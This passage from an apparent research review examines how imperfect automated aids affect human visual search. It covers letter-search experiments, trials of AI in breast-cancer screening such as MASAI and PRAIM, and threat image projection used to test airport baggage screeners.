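With every aid, people found fewer than 70% of the targets on unmarked images, compared with 74% for the unaided group. People with an aid may have been stricter about reporting a target, since they almost never reported a T in an image without one.

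The clearest decline was in rejecting false marks. People accepted significantly more of them with the 95%-correct aid than with the 50%-correct one, even though they only had to look at the letter inside the box to check a mark. The fall from 67% to 52% in finding unmarked targets is less certain, because each person using the 90%-correct aid saw only four such images.

### Does the pattern hold up?

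The next three experiments, with nearly 1,200 participants, gave mixed results. The third varied the kind of error the aid made. When its only errors were missed targets, people found 48% of them with a 70%-correct aid and 37% with a 90%-correct one, but that difference could be due to chance. When two-thirds of the errors were missed targets and the rest were false marks, the share of missed targets that people found showed a statistically significant fall, from 46% to 26%. But when two-thirds of the errors were false marks, the share of false marks that people rejected rose from 58% to 89% as the aid improved.

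The four aided experiments include eleven comparisons between an aid that was 70% correct and one that was 90% correct. With the more accurate aid, people found a smaller share of the Ts in unmarked images in five comparisons, a larger share in five and the same share in one. They rejected a smaller share of its false marks in five comparisons and a larger share in six. These experiments therefore don't show that people generally catch a smaller share of a more accurate aid's errors.

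Matzen and colleagues suspect that the difference in results came from the participants. For the second experiment, they accepted only workers with a "master" qualification, which the recruitment site gives to people with a record of good work. They could not find enough of these workers for the later experiments. The participants they recruited instead caught fewer errors whatever the aid's accuracy, so their detection rate had less room to fall when the aid was more accurate.

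Some people seem to have stopped checking the aid's marks. When the aid's only errors were false marks, five of about 30 people accepted all or nearly all of the false marks from an aid that was 70% correct, and eleven of about 30 did so when it was 90% correct. People who accepted a false mark also answered faster than those who rejected it. But people who missed an unmarked target generally took as long as those who found one, which suggests that they had searched for it and failed to see it.

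People in Matzen's experiments got no feedback, so they could learn how often the aid was wrong only by noticing its errors. The lack of feedback may have hidden part of the effect, since criterion shifts were larger with feedback in the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, did give participants feedback and a bonus for good performance. The 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was reliable 65% or 90% of the time. People with the more reliable aid made faster and more accurate decisions, but they were also more likely to accept its wrong advice. Showing them more about how the aid had reached its recommendation did not prevent this. The task involved comparing numbers on a display,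 so it is weak evidence about visual search, but the result suggests that people are more likely to accept a more reliable aid's errors even when they have a reason to try.

### Do warnings help?

Matzen's fourth and fifth experiments changed only the instructions. The figures below are averages over aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% correct.

| Final instruction | Targets found on unmarked images |
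|---|---|
| Classify all images as well as you can | 26% |
| Images with a T matter most | 31% |
| Images without a T matter most | 42% |
| Look out for the aid's errors in general | 37% |
| Look out especially for targets the aid missed | 31% |
| Look out especially for false marks | 29% |

The most effective instruction was to concentrate on images without a T, with no mention of missed targets. Matzen and colleagues think people took this as a reason to search the images without a box, and so found some of the targets there. A specific warning about missed targets did not reliably help. The general warning worked better than the plain instruction to classify everything well, but people still overlooked most of the unmarked targets.

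Overconfidence in the aid might explain some of these misses. In the second experiment, people using the 50%-correct aid who overestimated its accuracy responded correctly to 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. But missing errors could also lead people to overestimate the aid, since someone who notices few errors will naturally think it is accurate. Across the whole experiment, 98 people underestimated the aid's accuracy and only 42 overestimated it, so overconfidence can't be the usual reason for missing its errors.

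### Can an aid that is wrong half the time help?

Matzen and colleagues concluded that even an aid that finds only half of the targets can improve people's performance. In the second experiment, people with a 50%-correct aid were right on 87% of the images, compared with 80% for the unaided group. But only the aided group had the "master" qualification, so some of the difference may be due to better workers. The aided group still found fewer of the unmarked targets than the unaided group did, and its higher qualification makes that loss more convincing.

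The third experiment allows a fairer comparison, since neither group needed the qualification. One of its aids made no false marks but missed 36 of the 72 targets. People using it missed about 19 of those 36, while unaided people missed about 19 of all 72. The aid therefore did not help people find more targets, and the slightly higher overall accuracy of those using it (83%, against 80% for unaided people) came from fewer false alarms. This fits the earlier calculation from Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe's experiment, in which an aid had to mark about 61% of targets to be worth having.

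Even that comparison is flawed, because Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who was right on fewer than 60% of the images. This removed people who clicked at random, but someone who simply agreed with an aid that was right 70% of the time would have passed. The aided groups may therefore include careless people whom the rule would have removed from the unaided group, which would make aided performance look worse.

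Earlier research put the break-even point somewhat higher than 50%. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on imperfect automation in 2007 and estimated that an aid stops helping when its reliability falls below roughly 70%. They included only experiments in which people could see the underlying information themselves and knew the aid might be wrong. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Using 12 studies, they estimated 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The 70% figure is therefore a rough average over different tasks, and an aid that is correct 50% of the time could still be useful in some of them.

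A more basic problem is that the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of an aid when targets are rare. In breast screening, software that never marked anything would be right for about 99.5% of women. Rein and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It comfortably passed the 65% threshold when they counted many harmless pairs that it had rightly ignored, but fell well short when they counted none.

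The rarity of targets also affects which of an aid's errors are rare. With Matzen's 90%-correct aid, 89% of the marks were on a real target, so people had some reason to stop checking them. In breast screening, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% would be right about only 9% of the women it marked, so radiologists would still have to check its marks. The rare errors would be the cancers it left unmarked, and they would be much rarer than any errors Matzen tested.

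### Should an aid make more false marks or miss more targets?

Most aids can be set to mark more places, which reduces missed targets but adds false marks. To predict how people will respond, researchers distinguish between compliance, acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance, doing nothing when it gives none. Joachim Meyer proposed this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In his experiment, students adjusted only partly to the quality of a warning signal and kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance.

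Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. In their experiment, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the trials. Some students had no aid and some had a perfect voice alarm. For the rest, the alarm was correct in 60% of trials, and its errors were all false alarms for some students and all misses for others. The students knew which kind of error to expect and received feedback after every trial.

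| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Alarm's errors that students accepted | – | – | 35% | 5% |

The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. They didn't, and their joystick work suffered even during the silent periods. Eye tracking in Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had also suggested that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the instruments and away from their other tasks.

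Matzen's participants had the opposite difficulty. In the second experiment, they rejected nearly all the false marks but overlooked at least a third of the targets on unmarked images. The tasks differed in how much work it took to catch each kind of error. The students had to read the same gauge whether they were checking an alarm or looking for an unannounced failure. In Matzen's images, checking a box meant looking at one letter, but finding an unmarked T could mean examining all ten.

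Misses were also common in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. The miss-prone alarm signaled only 8 of 40 failures, so 44% of its silent trials contained a failure, and the students watched the gauge accordingly. They were ready to report a failure on weak evidence, and reported one in 18% of the silent trials without a failure.

Extra false marks are therefore worth accepting when a person can check a mark much more quickly and reliably than they can search the image again. Suppose a lower threshold makes an aid mark one more real target and ten more harmless places. In Matzen's second experiment, with the 70%-correct aid, a mark raised the chance that people would find a target from 66% to nearly 100%. At the rates in that experiment, people would accept fewer than one of the ten false marks. But in the mammography experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, readers accepted 79% of the AI's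 false marks on harmless masses, so ten such marks would lead to about eight false recalls.

False marks might keep people alert. When Matzen's aid was 90% correct, people found 44% of the targets on unmarked images if most of the aid's errors were false marks, and 26% if most were misses. Chance could explain the difference. Any benefit must have a limit, because radiologists using older CAD dismissed some correct marks along with the many false ones.

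### Fewer misses in total

People missed fewer targets with the better aid, even where they caught a smaller share of its errors, because it left fewer targets unmarked. The next table shows the average number of targets each person missed on unmarked images, in the three sets of conditions where the share they found fell most clearly.

| Targets missed, out of those on unmarked images | Aid 70% correct | Aid 80% correct | Aid 90% correct |
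|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, all three kinds of error | 4.1 of 12 | 2.6 of 8 | 1.9 of 4 |
| Third experiment, two-thirds of errors were misses | 13.0 of 24 | 9.8 of 16 | 5.9 of 8 |
| Third experiment, all errors were misses | 18.7 of 36 | 13.7 of 24 | 7.6 of 12 |

The reduction was almost guaranteed, because the 90%-correct aid in the second experiment left only four targets on unmarked images. People using the 70%-correct aid missed about four such targets, so people using the 90%-correct aid could have skipped the unmarked images entirely without missing more.

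A smaller improvement in the aid offers less protection against a fall in the share of unmarked cancers the radiologist finds. In the earlier example, the radiologist found 420 of 500 cancers with an aid that marked 400. If a better aid marks 450 and the radiologist still finds 90% of the marked cancers, that gives 405. The radiologist then has to find 15 of the 50 unmarked cancers to match the old total, so the better aid would lead to fewer cancers being found only if the share of unmarked cancers found fell from 60% to below 30%. The largest fall between any of Matzen's 70%-correct and 90%-correct aids was from 46% to 26%, and that came after the number of unmarked targets had dropped by two-thirds, compared with half in this example.

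## Has newer AI changed the results in breast screening?

Studies of newer AI have found that it increases cancer detection with little or no rise in recalls, an improvement that the large American studies of older CAD did not find. The newer systems are neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms to recognize cancer. Screening services also use them differently from older CAD, so better software may not fully explain the better results.

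### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, the rate of interval cancers.

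The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious places on those with scores of 8 or more. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score up to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on at the end of the reading. For the 1.2% of mammograms that the AI rated as highest risk, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

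| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

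In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. It led to 83 more recalls and found 76 more cancers, or about one extra recall for each extra cancer. For older CAD, Fenton's first study reported 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer, and Nishikawa's seven studies imply about 27. Discrimination, calculated with the d' formula, rose from 2.8 to 3.0 in MASAI but barely changed at the seven facilities in Fenton's study. The MASAI figures cover the whole reading process, including the consensus meetings where two radiologists settled difficult cases.

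The gain seems to have grown during the trial. For the first 80,033 women, Sánchez gives interim figures of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more, but the difference between 20% and the later 29% is small enough to be chance.

### What non-inferiority means here

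The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Under the trial's planned non-inferiority margin, AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of the usual reading, and it passed narrowly.

The trial therefore gives good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers. It does not show that AI reduced them or that the two rates are equal, since an increase of 10% or 15% would still fit the data. The 20% margin, about 19 more interval cancers in a group of this size, is a judgement about how much harm would be tolerable in exchange for less reading work.

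The AI group had 12% fewer cancer diagnoses in the years after screening, a difference that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls nonsignificant. Some reports presented this as an effect of AI, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which stated that AI-supported screening reduces these diagnoses by 12%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively, and even the difference in subtypes could be due to chance.

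The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, at screening or within the next two years. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Undiagnosed cancers in the other group presumably account for most of the difference of 65. Some of those will be found at the next screen, and some might never have caused harm.

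Finding such cancers raises measured sensitivity whether or not it helps the women. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the rise does not depend on having fewer interval cancers. On the whole, the extra cancers do look worth finding, since 53 of the 76 were invasive, most of the increase was in small tumours, and low-grade DCIS, the type least likely to become dangerous, did not increase.

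MASAI covered only one round of screening. Nishikawa's argument about earlier diagnosis is also a reason to expect the gain in detection to shrink in later rounds. A smaller gain would not mean that the software had stopped helping.

### A warning after a normal reading

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group in Germany. Their study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI. If either used it, the woman was counted in the AI group.

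The viewer used AI to tag 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the worklist and to provide a "safety net" for the 1.5% that the software rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these most suspicious mammograms without marks. The viewer displayed a warning only if the radiologist called the mammogram normal, showing the suspicious place with a request for a second look.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 17.6% more than the 5.7 per 1,000 in the other group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower in the AI group, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

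The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to clear the mammograms tagged "normal", then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the old one had better tools for comparing images. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the AI group had only 8% more cancers found per 1,000 women and 16% more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues chose their adjustment method after testing several on simulated data, and a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as it should. But a result that changes this much with adjustment is less secure than MASAI's.

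More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, and chance could explain that increase. In this respect PRAIM is more like the studies of older CAD than like MASAI.

The safety net would have produced 3,959 warnings if no radiologist had noticed anything in those mammograms, but it actually showed 2,233. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these warnings (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and may have flagged some of the cancers. If all 204 would otherwise have been missed, they would amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0.

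The "normal" tag provides rare evidence of how people search real mammograms that an aid has left unmarked. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with the tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer to report, they found 25 among the 107,164 mammograms that the software would have tagged, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while the warnings helped them find up to 204 more, a trade-off that laboratory research predicts.

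But the evidence for the loss is weak. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and these figures are not adjusted for who chose to use the AI. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with the tag (1.2% against 1.1%), so they do not seem to have become less willing to recall them. But they read the tagged mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor a warning.

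### Readers who decide before they see the AI's answer

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram independently. Any case that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's findings for the first time. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for non-inferiority. Replacing one radiologist with AI also lowered recalls by 4%.

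Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told AuntMinnie that it was now "safe to say" that AI could assist and replace radiologists' readings (*Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*). The study is less useful as evidence about aided search. The radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's output, so it could cause them to miss a cancer only in the consensus discussion.

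Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, came closest to measuring how the software's marks affect a single reader. At six South Korean hospitals, 24,543 women each had their mammograms read by one breast radiologist, who recorded a decision that could not be changed. The radiologist then saw the software's score and marks and made a final decision. General radiologists, who did not specialise in breast imaging, later read the same mammograms in a simulation that did not affect the women's care.

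| | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Breast radiologists before seeing the marks | 123 | 1,100 |
| Breast radiologists after seeing the marks | 140 | 1,113 |
| General radiologists before seeing the marks | 95 | 1,548 |
| General radiologists after seeing the marks | 120 | 1,690 |
| AI alone | 128 | 1,535 |

The breast radiologists found 17 more cancers, while false recalls stayed at about 975. They must have dropped some recalls as well as adding others. They also found at least 12 cancers that the AI alone had missed, so they did not always dismiss an area because the software had not flagged it.

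As in Freer and Ulissey's study of older CAD, the radiologists may have hurried the first reading because they knew marks were coming. A radiologist may also decide to recall a woman with cancer, then reverse the decision because the software has marked nothing. The woman then gets no tests, and her cancer enters the figures only if someone diagnoses it by another route. The study is therefore better at counting the extra cancers found with the software than those missed because of it. Chang and colleagues plan to report interval cancers later.

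The general radiologists gained more, but they did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. They recalled significantly more women and found somewhat fewer cancers, though the difference in cancers found could be due to chance. They seem to have accepted many of the AI's false marks and still missed some cancers it had marked correctly. The less experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study also had trouble telling good advice from bad.

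### How often do readers overrule the software?

Readers reject most of what the newer systems flag, as they did with older CAD, but the rate varies widely. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues counted what happened to the cases that only the AI had flagged. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) gives the same counts for the Swedish study.

| Study | What readers reviewed | Cases | Women recalled | Cases in which this led to a cancer diagnosis |
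|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The highest AI scores | 655 | 39% | – |
| PRAIM | Warnings after a normal reading | 2,233 | 24% | 9.1% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Cases flagged only by AI | 1,886 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Aberdeen | Cases flagged only by AI | 1,345 | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Readers sensibly accepted a larger share of flags when the software flagged only the cases it rated most suspicious. Even so, the MASAI radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores, although they were instructed to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. In Aberdeen, readers most often dismissed a flag because the same feature appeared unchanged on an earlier mammogram (54%), and next most often because it looked harmless (30%). Most of the reviews there took 30 seconds or less.

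In ScreenTrustCAD, the panels were more likely to recall a woman flagged by a radiologist than one flagged by the AI. Doctors found cancer in 9 of the 1,858 women flagged by one radiologist alone and in 19 of the 1,886 flagged only by the AI, so the AI's flags led to about twice as many diagnoses from a third as many recalls. A low recall rate doesn't show that the readers were wrong, but these numbers, though small, suggest that the panels gave the AI's flags too little weight compared with a colleague's. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers plan to use interval cancers to check how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

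Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, so they already had 39 months of follow-up. They replaced the second reader's original decision with that of Google's AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled the cases that required arbitration under each centre's rules.

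Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screen. After arbitration, only 9% and 8% were still flagged. In arbitration, the pairs had overruled the AI in 93 women with cancer. The cancer was found at the original screen in 13 of these women, between screens in 28 and at the next screen in 52.

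Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, describe these as correct AI decisions that the readers mistakenly overruled. In many cases, that gives the AI too much credit. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. Of those 84, the AI failed to mark the cancer in 36 and marked only the cancer in just 24. A reader who rejects a mark on a harmless spot has judged that mark correctly, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere.

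Arbitration also raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, sparing about 3,900 healthy women a recall, while the number of cancers recalled fell by about 117. Roughly 33 false recalls were avoided for each cancer not recalled. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much the women with those cancers would have gained from a diagnosis months or years earlier.

### Why did newer AI do better than older CAD?

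*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises readers not to use it, because the three studies addressed different questions. PRAIM addressed a different question from all three.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD | AI-STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two readers, different women | Two readers, different women | Two readers, same women | One reader, same women |
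| Random assignment | Yes | No | No | No |
| What readers saw before deciding | Score first, marks last | "Normal" tag first, warning last | Nothing until the consensus discussion | Score and marks after a first decision |
| Change in cancers found | +29% | +18% | +4% | +14% |
| Change in recalls | +8% | −2.5% | −4% | +1% |

The software has certainly improved. Older CAD made roughly 500 or more false marks for each cancer it marked. In PRAIM, warnings appeared on fewer than 1% of mammograms, and about one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist has far more reason to take such a warning seriously. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% against the reader's 43.7%, with a specificity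 of 94.3% against 95.2%. (Both sensitivities look low because the count included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.)

Better software does not necessarily improve screening. Warren and colleagues tested the same version of Google's system with arbitration, in which people decided which of its flags to follow. Most of the software's advantage disappeared at that step. Sensitivity was only 1.2 percentage points higher than with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance.

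The way services use the software is therefore a plausible part of the explanation. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI found a larger gain than ScreenTrustCAD partly because its radiologists had the scores and marks while reading. But the two studies also used different software. Showing marks late can't by itself explain the contrast with older CAD, since the FDA approved the older ImageChecker for second reading, with marks appearing after an unaided search. PRAIM's warning was more selective, appearing only when the radiologist and the software disagreed.

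The newer studies also use a different comparison. American studies of older CAD mostly compared one reader using CAD with one reader working alone, whereas MASAI and PRAIM compared AI-supported reading with two readers. Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so it should be harder for the newer AI to show a gain. However, European services recall far fewer women than American ones, 1.9% in MASAI's comparison group against about 10% at Fenton's seven facilities before CAD. Readers who recall so few women may pass over more cancers that are visible on the mammogram, which software could then point out. A co-author of Fenton's 2007 study, commenting on Topol's newsletter, warned against assuming that the Swedish results would carry over to American screening, which has single readers and higher false-positive rates. Randomised trials under way in Britain and the United States should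 help to show whether the results hold there.

MASAI also changed how common cancer was in each pile of mammograms, and the radiologists were told this. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to recall women more readily when the score was high and less readily when it was low. They call this a "beneficial bias", and it makes good use of the low-prevalence effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score, 10, to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If the share in MASAI was similar, about one in 13 women with a score of 10 had a cancer found at screening, compared with one in 1,100 of the rest.

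A difference in prevalence that large could change how people read mammograms even if the software marked nothing. Evans's radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancer was common, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists reading an enriched list flagged far more women than the original screeners had. Higher prevalence can't explain the gain in AI-STREAM, because the software did not sort the mammograms. But that study had no random assignment, and losses could easily have gone undetected.

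A trial would have to vary these causes one at a time to separate them. For example, it could give some radiologists the scores without the marks and others the marks without the scores, while keeping the number of readers the same. None of these studies did so. MASAI randomly assigned women to a whole screening system, so its results are strong evidence about that system but can't show how much of the gain came from the marks.

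MASAI's overall results also cannot show whether radiologists missed more of the cancers to which the software gave low scores. In the Norwegian study, the same version of the software gave its top score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%, knowing that the software had not rated them high-risk. If radiologists missed more cancers in that group, a larger gain in detection among women with a score of 10 could hide this in MASAI's totals.

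## What do projected threat images show about airport screeners?

Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images that airport screeners inspect at work. Airports use it to make threats less rare, to give screeners feedback and to measure how well they search. Because the airport knows which images contain an added threat, it can find out within seconds whether a screener missed one, whereas breast screening services wait years to learn which cancers their radiologists missed.

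### How a projection works

In the usual version for cabin baggage, the software picks a passenger's bag at random and merges its X-ray image with that of a threat from its library. The screener might see a pistol in a suitcase that holds only clothes. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, a message reveals the test and the system records a hit. If the screener does not respond within a set time, a message reveals the missed threat and the system records a miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

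Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically project threats into 1% to 4% of bags. At the European airport they studied, a screener who caught a projected threat then had to inspect the image again without it, because the bag could also contain a real threat.

Another version inserts a complete image of a different bag with a threat inside. Staff can discard unrealistic images beforehand, but the method works only where screeners can't see the actual bags, as with hold luggage.

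### What the rules say

The EU's 2015 aviation security regulation sets requirements for threat image projection (TIP) systems but does not require airports to install them. Screeners must get no warning that a projection is coming. Threats must appear in varying positions, and the system must store each screener's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the projections are realistic and the image libraries are up to date. Software that automatically clears simple bags may not clear a bag with a projected threat, because the screener would then never see the test.

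Screeners normally need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. They can train on the job with TIP instead if they spend at least a third of their working hours on equipment with a library of at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threats. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required screeners who renew their certificates to pass an image test and either a theory test or an interview. They must also have their work evaluated or take a practical test.

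Many countries require threat image projection (TIP), according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) lists the libraries that airports may install.

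The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2003 that the TSA was not using TIP but planned to activate it fully that October. In 2005, GAO found that the TSA used TIP only at passenger checkpoints, so it had less information about how well its staff screened checked luggage.

### What the messages teach

The EU regulation requires a message after every projected threat and whenever a screener reports a threat in a bag where the system projected none.

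| What is in the image | Screener reports a threat | Screener clears the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Projected threat | Message: you found a test image | Message: you missed a test image |
| Real threat | Message: no test image here | No message |
| Nothing dangerous | Message: no test image here | No message |

A screener who spots a real bomb therefore gets the same message as one who is suspicious of a hair dryer. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may take that message to mean the bag is safe. As a safeguard, staff must still search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. But almost every such search ends without a bomb, which could reinforce the mistake. Frequent covert tests, in which someone carries a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, give screeners a reason to doubt that the message means the bag is safe.

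The system sends no message when a screener correctly clears a harmless bag. This may be an advantage, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments that gave feedback after every image.

Riz à Porta and colleagues expect feedback to motivate screeners and so improve detection. The studies they cite are about job satisfaction, sleep deprivation and reaction times, so it is only a reasonable guess that feedback also helps screeners find weapons.

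### How many projected threats make a fair score?

Luck strongly affects scores in a short run of tests. A screener who finds 80% of projected threats in the long run would score between about 72% and 88% on most sets of 100. Psychologists describe this problem using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. The usual minimum reliability for comparing groups is 0.7. Decisions about one person, such as ordering extra training, require at least 0.8.

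Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's results on odd and even days. Buser and colleagues report that this comparison gave a reliability above 0.7 for hold baggage but no higher than 0.58 for cabin baggage. Cabin screeners may have found so many of the projected threats that their scores could not differ much. The hold baggage system also used complete images, which staff could check for difficulty. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling more data and using a large image library, but did not work out how many projections are needed for a reliable score.

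Buser and colleagues did, using nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners between 2015 and 2019. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how well the scores on one half matched those on the other. Reliability rose with the number of projections almost exactly as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the original reliability, and k is the number of projections used for the new score divided by the number used for the original. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many projections.

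| Reliability | Projections needed, first six months | Projections needed, last six months | Screeners who saw too few, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

By the end, the airport could not reliably rank most of its screeners on six months of data. The number of projections needed for a reliable ranking had doubled because average hit rates had risen and the screeners' scores had moved closer together. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned what was in the library. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every object shown from four angles. At the average of 345 projections in six months, a screener would see a particular image only about once in three years, but the same object at least once a year.

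### Do projected threats look real?

Some projected threats look odd enough for screeners to recognize them as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projections from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. In some images, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an angle to everything packed around it. Others showed a threat in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the projections unrealistic for loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

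These figures probably overstate how often screeners recognise a test at work. The raters knew that every image contained a projection, had an hour's instruction on what could look wrong and could display a frame around the threat. But screeners may respond to flaws they can't describe.

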